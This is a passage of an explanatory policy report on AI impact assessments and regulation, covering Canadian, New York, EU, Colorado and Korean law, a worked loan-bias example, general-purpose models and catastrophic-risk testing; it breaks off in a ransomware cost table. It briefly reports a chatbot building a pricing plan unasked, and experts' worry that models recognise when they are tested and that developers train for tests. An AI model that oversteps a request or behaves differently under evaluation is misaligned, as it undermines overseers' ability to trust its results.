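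The requirements can be light. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that helps sort old unemployment insurance claims for recalculation. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the model received a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which placed it at Level I. It therefore needed no peer review or public notice. The low level seems reasonable, because if a claimant asks about a file, an officer goes ahead with the recalculation.

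### A bank's loan-scoring model

A hypothetical bank in the EU illustrates conditions that suit impact assessment. The bank wants a model to predict which applicants for personal loans will repay, and to refuse those whose predicted risk is too high.

The bank's assessment starts with the model's purpose, which is to score applications for one product, loans of up to €20,000, in one country. The model will not be used to set interest rates or target advertising. Because the activity is clearly defined, the bank will know that it needs a new assessment if it later wants to use the scores for mortgages.

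The bank then lists the groups the model could treat unfairly. Consumer organisations warn that people born abroad often have short credit histories in their new country. The bank has identity documents for past customers, so it can check how the model treats those born abroad. Checking for characteristics such as ethnicity or disability would be harder, because lenders often lack those data and the law restricts collecting them.

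Next the bank tests the model on 10,000 old loans. It chooses loans from a period when it lent to nearly everyone who applied, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Repaid | 7,200 (90%) | 1,700 (85%) |
| Model would approve | 6,400 (80%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Defaults among those approved | 256 (4%) | 48 (4%) |
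| Good payers refused | 1,056 (15%) | 548 (32%) |

The approval rate for people born abroad is three-quarters of the rate for others. American employment regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, though EU law sets no such figure. The ratio alone does not prove that the model is unfair, because the two groups also repaid at different rates. But a model that predicted repayment perfectly would have approved 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other, a much smaller gap. The clearest evidence of a fault is in the last row, which shows that the model would turn away about a third of the foreign-born borrowers who repaid, more than twice the share in the other group.

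The bank can make this prediction because it has thousands of similar cases with known outcomes. The assessor has the information because the bank holds the records. If the bank had bought the model from a supplier that kept the workings secret, it could still run the test but might not find the cause.

The cause here is the heavy weight the model gives to the length of an applicant's domestic credit history. The bank considers keeping its old scoring method, sending all refusals to a human, or replacing the credit history with records of rent payments. When it tries the rent records, the model approves 1,440 of the 2,000 foreign-born borrowers, or 72 per cent, and still only 4 per cent of those approved had defaulted. The share of good payers it refuses falls from 32 to 19 per cent, and the ratio of approval rates rises to 0.9. Because the model is not yet in use, the change takes only a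 few weeks of work.

After launch, the bank compares approval rates every quarter. With 200 foreign-born applicants a month, the monthly rate could move by about six percentage points in either direction by chance alone. Over a quarter the range is under four points, which is small enough for the bank to detect a real change. The bank also approves a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, because otherwise it could never learn that the model had started to refuse good payers again. If something goes wrong, the bank can correct the model and invite refused applicants to reapply. Some of them will have lost a car or a job in the meantime, but the damage is limited and the bank can see it early.

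The example meets all five conditions, but a single bank's assessment would miss a common-cause failure. If most of the country's banks bought the same scoring model, a fault in it would make them all refuse credit to the same people, while each bank would assume that a customer it refused could try elsewhere. Meeting the conditions also depends on the model having a narrow purpose. The policy writer Dean Ball objects that such assessments suit general-purpose models badly, because nobody can list their uses in advance.

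### Dependence on the firm

The invented bank wanted to find the fault, but Selbst's argument is about firms that might not. He thinks impact assessments are most useful where a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, where the people who could investigate them have too little reason to, and where the public has no other way to find out. Algorithms fit this description well. But under these conditions the regulator depends on the firm's expertise and information. The firm therefore has a good deal of discretion over what it examines and how, and the regulation will not work without some willing cooperation from it.

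Selbst expects two ordinary business motives, making money and avoiding liability, to interfere. A manager at the bank might ask why anyone should record that the model rejects a third of the foreign-born applicants who would repay, when a rejected applicant's lawyer could later obtain the document. The safest course for the firm would be to run a vaguer test, and the assessment would then look complete without anyone having lied.

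Hiring outside assessors does not solve this, in his view, because they would depend on the firms for income and benefit from a reputation for being friendly. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), an assessor may also find no record of how the training data was assembled, because developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional.

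Selbst still supports impact assessments because of their two aims. The first is to make developers think about social effects early, while changes are easy to make. He considers this difficult in the short term. The second is to produce records from which lawmakers can learn which choices lead to which harms. This does not need full compliance, because a regulator can learn more from partial records than from none. He also hopes that documentation will slowly become normal professional practice.

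If only careful firms write honest impact assessments, lawmakers will learn mostly about careful firms, and these partial records can mislead them. The records would still help lawmakers see what a good test looks like and then require it from every firm.

### Repair and measurement

Kaminski sees a bias towards repair in risk regulation, and that bias would remain even if every firm cooperated. The bank's assessors, for example, asked how to narrow the approval gap but not whether a machine should refuse people credit at all.

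She also argues that risk regulation works best on harms that people can count. The bank's table included the approval gap because it is a number, but had no column for the humiliation an applicant may feel when turned down by a system that nobody at the branch can explain. Setting a threshold such as four-fifths can make a political choice about how much inequality to accept look like a technical one. Injured people usually get no compensation from the process. Under ordinary liability law, a victim can sue, and the damages give the maker a reason to improve the product. The lighter forms of AI regulation lack this feedback.

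How serious these problems are depends on the kind of risk regulation, of which Kaminski distinguishes at least four models:

1. Quantitative risk assessment, which American agencies developed between the 1960s and 1980s and which relies heavily on calculation.
2. Democratic oversight, as under NEPA, where the assessment informs the public and gives it a say.
3. A British approach, in which regulators direct their own staff and enforcement towards the largest risks.
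4. Enterprise risk management, in which an organisation manages its own risks with the help of standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The models differ in how binding the law is and in who must answer to whom. Canada's scheme combines the first two, since it calculates a score and publishes the form. Article 35 is closer to the fourth, because the assessment usually stays inside the organisation. Lawmakers who cite NEPA's success but don't provide for publication and lawsuits create a weaker scheme than NEPA.

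Defenders of impact assessment accept many of these criticisms but treat the problems as design faults. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) divides an assessment into ten components, the last covering harms and redress, and describes how each can fail. Reformers can use it to see what a particular law lacks. *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), by the American privacy group EPIC, compares existing and proposed laws against a list of essentials, including bias testing, performance audits and a weighing of costs and benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* points out that other fields have used such assessments for years, for example to check how a policy affects equality.

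The usual response to harms that are hard to count is to involve the people affected. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that developers should not define the impacts alone. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* tried this in three pilots, on city government in San José, support for victims of gender-based violence in South Africa, and a commercial wellness service in San Francisco. It reports that the assessments produced concrete findings that people could act on, but also showed the limits of participation. In the Netherlands, public bodies applied a fundamental-rights assessment to 15 of their algorithms between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Report publication*. These trials show that willing organisations can carry out such assessments, but they provide little evidence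 about reluctant ones, which were Selbst's concern.

Lawmakers can pair an assessment with a power to refuse. A European authority can forbid high-risk processing, and a Level IV system in Canada cannot run without the Treasury Board's approval. This answers Kaminski's objection in principle, but the power helps only if the organisation reports the risk honestly enough to trigger it.

### What organisations have done

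By February 2021, nearly two years after the directive took effect, Canada's departments had submitted only one assessment, and it came from the Treasury Board itself, according to the Globe and Mail, as cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The Globe and Mail also reported that the defence department had used AI in recruitment without completing an assessment.

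The number of Canadian algorithmic impact assessments had reached 22 by August 2024. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, found that nearly half covered systems at the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, who helped run the scheme at the Treasury Board, told her that the quality of the assessments had improved but remained uneven. IT departments had often completed the early forms alone, and he thought technical staff without legal or social expertise were poorly equipped to do so.

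Immigration lawyers told Kaye that the published forms were the main public source of information on software that affects their clients. For one system, which sorts applications for a youth work programme, the department also released an analysis of effects by gender and age. Lawyers learned from it that travel history and country of origin influence how the system categorises applicants. One of them, William Tao, who had criticised the scheme, called this disclosure "unheard of". The University of Ottawa's *Addressing gender bias in AI* describes the assessments as a step forward on bias but not enough by themselves.

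The number of missing assessments is harder to estimate. Canada published a register of government AI in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 federal bodies. They classed 86 per cent as internal tools for efficiency, which leaves about 57, more than twice the number of assessments published 15 months earlier. The comparison is rough, because the register includes early experiments, some public-facing tools make no decisions about anyone, and some internal tools do support such decisions. Das and colleagues also found that the register contains little information about how officials use their own judgment alongside the software, or about uncertainty in its results. The register also does not explain how to contest what a tool does.

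New York City's law is a harder test because it applies to private employers. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer must get an independent bias audit within the year before using such software, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much as the bank compared its approval rates. It is narrower than an impact assessment, but it depends on firms in the same way.

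For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law. An employer that uses no such software has nothing to publish, and an employer can also decide that its software falls outside the definition because a human makes the final choice. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

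In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Candidates seldom know that software has rejected them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most breaches.

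Selbst's prediction fits this record fairly well. Canadian departments, which have no profits to protect and answer to a central office, slowly produced some useful documents. New York's employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, and most published nothing.

### The law in December 2026

The EU already requires data protection assessments under Article 35 of the GDPR. Article 27 of its 2024 AI Act will add a second duty, a fundamental-rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk AI systems. This duty will apply to public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life and health cover. Each organisation will have to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system,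 and what happens if the harm occurs. It will have to send the results to a regulator, and can build on its data protection assessment where the two overlap.

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU amended the Act to simplify it and give companies more time. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026) records the European Parliament's final vote on 16 June as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) gives the new date for systems in areas such as credit scoring, employment and education as 2 December 2027. The law firm advises businesses to treat the change as extra time, not a real loosening of their duties. Until December 2027, the bank in the example needs only the Article 35 assessment.

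The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Colorado came closest to a general requirement for impact assessments. Its law of May 2024 would have made companies that use AI in important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing, complete an assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, before any of these duties had applied. The new version, due to start in January 2027, drops the impact assessments and relies on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and an opportunity for human review. Colorado therefore offers no evidence on whether private firms would have assessed their systems honestly.

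US federal agencies have to assess their own AI systems. A White House memorandum introduced this requirement in March 2024, and the Trump administration kept a version of it in the memorandum's April 2025 replacement. Agencies had until April 2026 to test and assess "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The 2025 memorandum does not cover national security systems or private companies.

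South Korea's general law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026 and treats loan screening as a high-impact use. Companies offering high-impact AI must manage its risks and provide for human oversight, but they need only make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights. They have a commercial reason to do so, because government bodies must give preference to assessed products when buying high-impact AI. The government promised at least a year without fines, so evidence on how companies respond will take time to appear.

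## General-purpose models without a defined use, 2021 to 2026

The first draft of the EU's AI Act was written as if the developer of every AI system that needed close regulation would know what it was for, as a bank does when it builds a model to score loans. This was not true of general-purpose models, and lawmakers spent three years deciding what to do about them.

### From uses to models in the AI Act

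The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted "specific uses" of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban uses with unacceptable risk. It would allow high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, if the system met requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and other matters, and passed a check before sale. It would impose few or no duties on uses with limited or minimal risk.

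A system's risk level depended mainly on its intended purpose, a concept the European Commission took from product safety law. The concept works well for toys, because their use seldom changes after sale. The Commission also limited its list of stand-alone high-risk uses to those whose harms had already appeared or probably soon would. This limit is reasonable for hiring software, but it can leave out harms that have no record yet.

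A language model has no intended purpose in this sense. One person can use it to rank job applicants and another to write a birthday poem. All such models would have been high-risk if the law had classified them by every possible use, but hardly any would have been if it had classified them by the uses their developers specifically intended.

EU governments first chose to leave general-purpose models out of the AI Act. Slovenia, which was chairing their meetings, drafted the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text under which general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and triggered none of the Act's requirements. The governments' draft of 25 November 2022, which Kolt (2024) examined in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, instead applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that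 people might use in high-risk ways. But a developer could escape these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. Kolt objected that such instructions would free the developer of all responsibility. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the date on that draft, and it gained 100 million users within two months.

The final *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) keeps the list of uses and adds a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter covers any model that "displays significant generality", regardless of how its developer sells it. Developers generally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act has a separate annex for each requirement (EU-OSHA, 2024). Developers of the most capable models must also test them with hostile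 prompts, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. Whether a model belongs to this group depends partly on the computing power used to train it.

The rules on high-risk systems still depend on intended purpose. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider of a high-risk system states its purpose in the instructions, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must keep to it. The provider is responsible only for applications it could reasonably foresee. A deployer that changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool may therefore take on a provider's duties without having seen the training data.

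In an explanatory passage reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the lawmakers accept that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market or deployers are working with it. Even a careful assessment before release will therefore probably miss some capabilities.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 or later. For more than two years, a model's developer has duties under the Act, while a company that builds hiring software on the model does not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

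### The dentist's Catch-22

Some American states planned to require impact assessments for both narrow and general-purpose systems. Dean Ball argued against this in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, written after the November 2024 election. By then Colorado had passed such a law and other states were considering similar ones. Ball accepts that an assessment is defensible for a bank's loan model, which takes a lot of time and money to introduce anyway, but not for a dentist who tries out a new chatbot on some paperwork.

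The dentist gives the chatbot a few forms and some invented patient records. It completes the forms within seconds. After about 15 seconds it has designed a system that could cut the practice's time on paperwork by 80 per cent. Over the next 45 seconds, without being asked, it builds a statistical model of patients' future dental needs and a pricing plan that it calculates would raise revenue by 11 to 14 per cent.

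Colorado's law, which the state has since replaced, covered AI that materially affected whether consumers could get certain services, including health care, or on what terms. If a dentist used a chatbot to propose new prices, the law would probably apply, and she would have to write an impact assessment that set out the system's purpose, intended uses and setting. But she wouldn't yet know what the system could do, whether its proposals were sound or which of them she wanted. Ball calls this a Catch-22, because the dentist would have to describe the model's uses before she could get the experience she needed to describe them. Using the chatbot to write the assessment might require an assessment too.

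Ball expects larger firms to respond by centralising decisions about AI, stopping staff from experimenting, monitoring their computers and keeping to one plan for too long. These responses would do more harm with a general-purpose technology than with a loan model, because much of a general-purpose technology's value comes from uses that its users discover.

A commenter on the essay thought the dentist was at fault. The commenter called it "totally crazy" to change a business substantially with a system whose workings and reliability the owner does not understand. The commenter conceded that an impact assessment might be a particularly bad way to deal with this, but having no required checks seemed bad too.

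This objection is strong for the prices but weaker for the forms, because the dentist can read the forms before she sends them. The story also suggests a way out of the Catch-22, since she discovers the pricing plan while working with invented records, before any patient has paid a different price. A law could exempt such trials and require an assessment only before she charges patients under the plan. By then she would have a defined activity to assess, because the chatbot has produced an ordinary statistical program for setting prices, much like the bank's program for scoring loans.

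She would still be a poor assessor. Suppose 60 of her patients belong to an ethnic minority and the plan raises prices for half of them. With so few people, chance alone could move that share by about 13 percentage points in either direction, so she could not tell a built-in bias of ten points from chance. She also could not easily check the economics behind the plan. Ball's reader has no answer to his question of how a non-expert is supposed to assess an expert's work.

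People rely on many tools they don't understand. A dentist doesn't need to know how an X-ray machine works, because its maker has tested it for taking X-rays. But a chatbot's developer can't test it for setting dental prices if it doesn't know that dentists will use it that way.

### What a test of the model alone can show

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces this difficulty to how developers build the models. For a task-specific model, developers start with a task and a set of right answers, such as old loans marked as repaid or not. A general-purpose language model learns by predicting missing words in vast amounts of text, and people find tasks for it afterwards.

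The uses of a general-purpose model have little in common. Software that scores job applicants, borrowers or tenants raises much the same questions of fairness, privacy and explanation, so a single law can cover all three. A chatbot's uses raise more varied problems. It may put unsuitable content in children's stories, invent facts or expose a client's secrets when drafting legal documents, or write computer code with security holes. These uses mainly share technical features, such as the size of the underlying model. Wang and colleagues therefore expect rules aimed at the model to be broad but shallow.

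General-purpose models are also harder to test. A test on old loans, like the bank's, has an obvious target, covers the situations in which the model will work, and gives other testers the same result. For a general-purpose model, testers have to use benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, often multiple-choice questions that don't resemble what people do with the model. The results can also change when a customer rewords the instructions or fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples).

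Wang and colleagues borrow the term "framing trap" from Selbst and others to describe evaluating a technology without the people and institutions around it. An unfair loan refusal involves an applicant, a lender, a cut-off score and perhaps a clerk who never overrules the software. None of these is present when the developer tests the model, so Wang and colleagues argue that the test cannot show the concrete harm or who should answer for it. They make the same criticism of California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable "critical harm". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

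The argument is convincing for harms that depend on the setting, but less so for dangerous abilities. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester can discover this without knowing who the customers will be, and the developer can act on it. A test that finds no dangerous ability is less conclusive, because a customer's instructions or fine-tuning may bring out one that the tester missed.

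General-purpose models give the assessor more legal questions to consider. They can write articles and imitate voices, which raises problems of copyright, libel and fraud by impersonation that seldom arise with a loan model. Each of these has its own body of law and experts, as does the control of biological and chemical weapons, so a single form could hardly cover them all adequately.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Liability usually requires that a harm was foreseeable, and courts do not blame telephone makers for crimes that people plan by phone. Under American product law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. Fine-tuning alters the model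 itself, so a court would have to work out who changed what and which change caused the harm. They do not think this excuses developers, who are few, have great market power, and control what they release.

### Three remedies

Ball would exempt generative foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, from these state laws completely. He would also limit the laws to intentional discrimination. Existing civil rights law would still allow lawsuits over unintended discrimination.

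The exemption would solve the dentist's problem but create a loophole. If it covered products built on general-purpose models, a bank could avoid the assessment by replacing its loan model with a chatbot, while still making the same decisions about the same people. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of evasion, citing the EU's rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules targeted crops altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that the rules treated differently and that may be just as risky.

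They propose regulating uses and consequences, whatever the technology. The same lending rule would apply to a loan model, a chatbot and a human clerk. They would allow rules based on a model's technical features only as a last resort, under three conditions: regulating the use is impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the costs.

They also want regulators to look beyond the companies that supply AI to the whole "risk chain", the steps by which someone turns a bad intention into harm. For a biological weapon, the steps run from an idea to a genome on a computer, then to a live organism that someone has to grow, test and spread. A model may help with the early steps by summarising research, but an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. Regulators would list the obstacles at each step, find out which existing rules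 depend on them, and check whether AI makes them easier to overcome. If AI makes expert knowledge easier to get, controls on biological materials and laboratories become more important.

This approach can protect people even if the assessment of the model was wrong, but regulators can only draw a chain for a harm that somebody has already imagined.

Kolt starts from harms that nobody has predicted, or "black swans". The writer Nassim Taleb popularised this term for events with extreme effects that are hard to foresee and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt wants governments to try to anticipate large-scale harm from AI, and to use several kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail together. He also wants rules that still work as AI spreads, and experiments to find out which rules are effective. For example, a regulator could pay people who report flaws in high-risk systems, then plant some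 flaws to see whether anybody finds them.

Kolt would also give worst-case outcomes more weight when governments compare costs and benefits. He follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks that choosing the policy with the best worst case is usually a mistake but can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. Kolt's proposal revives part of the reasoning behind the worst-case rule of 1978. It also revives the problem of deciding how extreme a worst case to consider, because software has no physical limit comparable to a supertanker's cargo, which limits the size of a spill. Kolt offers his principles as a guide for designing regulation, so they do not solve this problem.

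Lawmakers could combine much of this by letting the dentist experiment freely, applying one rule on discriminatory pricing to whatever tool she uses, and preparing for a fault in the model that thousands of other practices also use. Such a fault is the hardest of these issues for any single assessor to see.

### A thousand deployers and one fault

Kolt argues that a defect in a general-purpose system is likely to spread to the products other companies build on it, so even a minor defect could be disastrous. He compares this to the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, in which a flaw in a widely used software framework exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers. That breach happened at a single company, so a closer parallel is the faulty update that the security firm CrowdStrike released in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate,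 and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals at the same time.

A simple calculation shows why separate assessments miss this danger. Suppose a thousand organisations each use AI in a way that has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and each failure causes one unit of harm. In one case, each organisation has its own system with its own faults, so the failures are independent. In the other, they all use the same model, and the only possible fault is in that model, which makes them all fail together.

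| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Each organisation's yearly chance of failure | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a thousand failures in a year | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Every organisation could write the same correct assessment in both worlds, even though only the world with the shared fault contains a catastrophe. Adding up the assessments would not reveal this difference, because the expected loss is one unit a year in both worlds.

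Even if only a tenth of each organisation's risk comes from the common model, there is still a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all thousand fail together. The expected loss may also be higher, because other clinics can take a clinic's patients when its system fails alone, but not when all the clinics fail at once. If each failure then causes five units of loss instead of one, the expected loss rises from one unit a year to five.

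Experience gives little warning of a shared fault. If faults were independent, the thousand organisations would see about ten failures in ten years and could learn from each. With a shared fault, there is a 99 per cent chance of no failures in ten years, and the first failure is the catastrophe. Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies whose errors show up early and are easy to correct is a strong reason against this arrangement.

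Using more than one model would reduce the danger. If ten unrelated models each served a hundred organisations, there would be about a 1 per cent chance each year that at least one failed. The expected loss would still be one unit, but a typical failure would affect a hundred organisations instead of a thousand. This works only if the models don't share faults, and Kolt notes that some vulnerabilities carry over from one model to another. Kolt calls for diversity among regulators and their methods, but the same reasoning applies to models.

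### Dividing the duties

Some duties belong with the deployer, in this case the dentist. She can state what she uses the model for, compare what different patients pay, review unusual cases herself, and keep a way to work when the model is down. The developer cannot do these things for her because they depend on her practice and her patients. It is fair to expect her to do them before the new prices take effect.

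Only the developer can document how it trained the model, test for dangerous abilities before release, and correct a fault at its source. It can also combine reports from its customers. If a thousand practices like the dentist's each reported on 60 minority patients, chance would move the combined result by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a bias of ten points would be obvious. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because other people will then have copies.

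Neither the dentist nor the developer can assess how much a whole society depends on one model. The dentist does not know what other practices use. The developer knows its own customers but not its rivals', may not know which customers could manage without it, and has little reason to advise them to buy elsewhere. The AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess systemic risks across the EU, but each developer can do this properly only for its own model. A public authority would have to collect the missing information and, if necessary, limit how many essential services rely on the same supplier. EU financial law offers a precedent. Banks and insurers must report which technology companies they depend on, and supervisors use the reports to identify the critical suppliers.

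Deliberate misuse also falls partly outside both sets of duties. A criminal who runs a copied model will not write an impact assessment, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists. The developer can prevent that harm only before it releases the weights or somebody steals them.

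## Assessing catastrophic risk from AI models, 2022 to 2026

To prevent misuse before releasing a model, a developer has to judge how much harm the model could do. Researchers first tried to make this judgment part of ordinary impact assessments by widening the assessments' scope and borrowing methods from other industries. In practice, developers came to rely mostly on tests of what a model can do.

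### Wider scope and borrowed methods

In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The drafts mentioned catastrophic risks but gave little detailed guidance on them. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed including "catastrophic-risk factors" in ordinary risk and impact assessments. Assessors would consider misuses and unintended uses as well as intended ones, and would rate the size of each impact on an existing NIST scale, with added factors that could lead to catastrophe for a whole society. One danger the paper described was a general-purpose model that fails in several critical applications at once.

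Barrett and colleagues wanted every piece of guidance to be something a firm could at least document and an outsider could check, even if nobody could yet measure the risk. This aim is sensible for a voluntary framework, and they thought courts and insurers might treat following the framework as evidence of due care. But a firm could document every step and still have no idea how likely a catastrophe was.

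Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, drew on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories to choose ten risk assessment techniques. In the fishbone method, assessors work backwards from a harm by repeatedly asking how it might occur. A bow tie diagram shows a harm's causes and consequences, with the measures that could prevent it or limit the damage. In the Delphi technique, an organiser collects and combines forecasts from several experts. A risk matrix ranks risks by likelihood and consequence.

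Koessler and Schuett left out techniques designed for hardware reliability. They thought that fault trees and event trees, which Rasmussen's team had used for reactors, might be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic, political and social events as well as failing parts. They said that the ten techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should still take the obvious step of learning from other industries. The techniques help people organise what they know, but they can't supply a missing likelihood, so a risk matrix filled in under deep uncertainty contains guesses that can be mistaken for findings.

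### From a probability to a threshold

Developers can work without an estimate of likelihood by using a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which stated safeguards are required. For example, a developer might decide that any model able to break into a well-defended company network by itself needs much stricter controls. The developer then tests whether its model can do this, without having to estimate how many criminals would try such an attack or what the damage would cost.

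Cybench, a common test of hacking ability, consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. A developer can run such a test before releasing a model, without knowing who its customers will be, and other testers can repeat it.

Testing a model's abilities still doesn't measure risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that unless someone measures the risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Testing each ability separately also misses how abilities combine, and leaves out the attackers and their targets.

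The tests also have problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who worried that models reach the top of the scale, that developers may train for the test, and that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Jackson and colleagues also found most thresholds too vague to enforce consistently. A threshold such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identifies the right danger but doesn't define how much help is meaningful.

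Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to judge probability in advance. They must already believe that models below it are safe enough to release with ordinary safeguards, and testing a model against the threshold cannot show whether that belief is right.

### What the AI Act and the EU code require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to test the capabilities and assess the risks of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Developers must also reduce risks, report incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, the same legal test that limits environmental assessments.

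Article 55 does not explain how to assess a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides a procedure. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused and must show compliance another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter sets out roughly the following steps.

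1. The developer identifies the systemic risks its model could create. It must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It writes scenarios that show how each risk could lead to harm.
3. It gathers evidence from research, past incidents and forecasts, and tests the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour nobody expected. Independent outside evaluators normally have to take part.
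4. It models the path from the AI model to the harm, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number, a cell in a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate".
5. It compares the result with criteria that it wrote down beforehand. These must include measurable tiers of risk, defined at least partly by capability, and a safety margin for errors in the assessment.
6. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.

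The developer sends a report on all this to the Commission's AI Office, normally before release, and continues to monitor the model afterwards. If the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, the developer must submit a first report within two days.

The sixth step goes further than NEPA, under which an agency may approve a project whatever its impact statement predicts. However, the developer writes its own criteria for the fifth step. In the wetland road example, this would mean the county chose how much flooding was too much. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and since August 2026 it can impose fines.

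The fourth step is the least settled. The code calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. A developer may report a "moderate" risk because it honestly has no number it can defend, but outsiders would find it hard to tell this from carelessness.

### A model of cyber misuse

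The work by Murray and colleagues, published in December 2025, is one of the first attempts to turn capability tests into an estimate of harm. They describe nine kinds of cyber attack, from fraud by amateur criminals to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiply four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

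They first estimate the harm without any useful help from AI, then ask how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to a model of a given ability.

Their worked example is ransomware against companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees. In this kind of attack, criminals copy and encrypt a company's files and demand money. These are the estimates without AI, with a low and a high value meant to leave a 5 per cent chance on either side:

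| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

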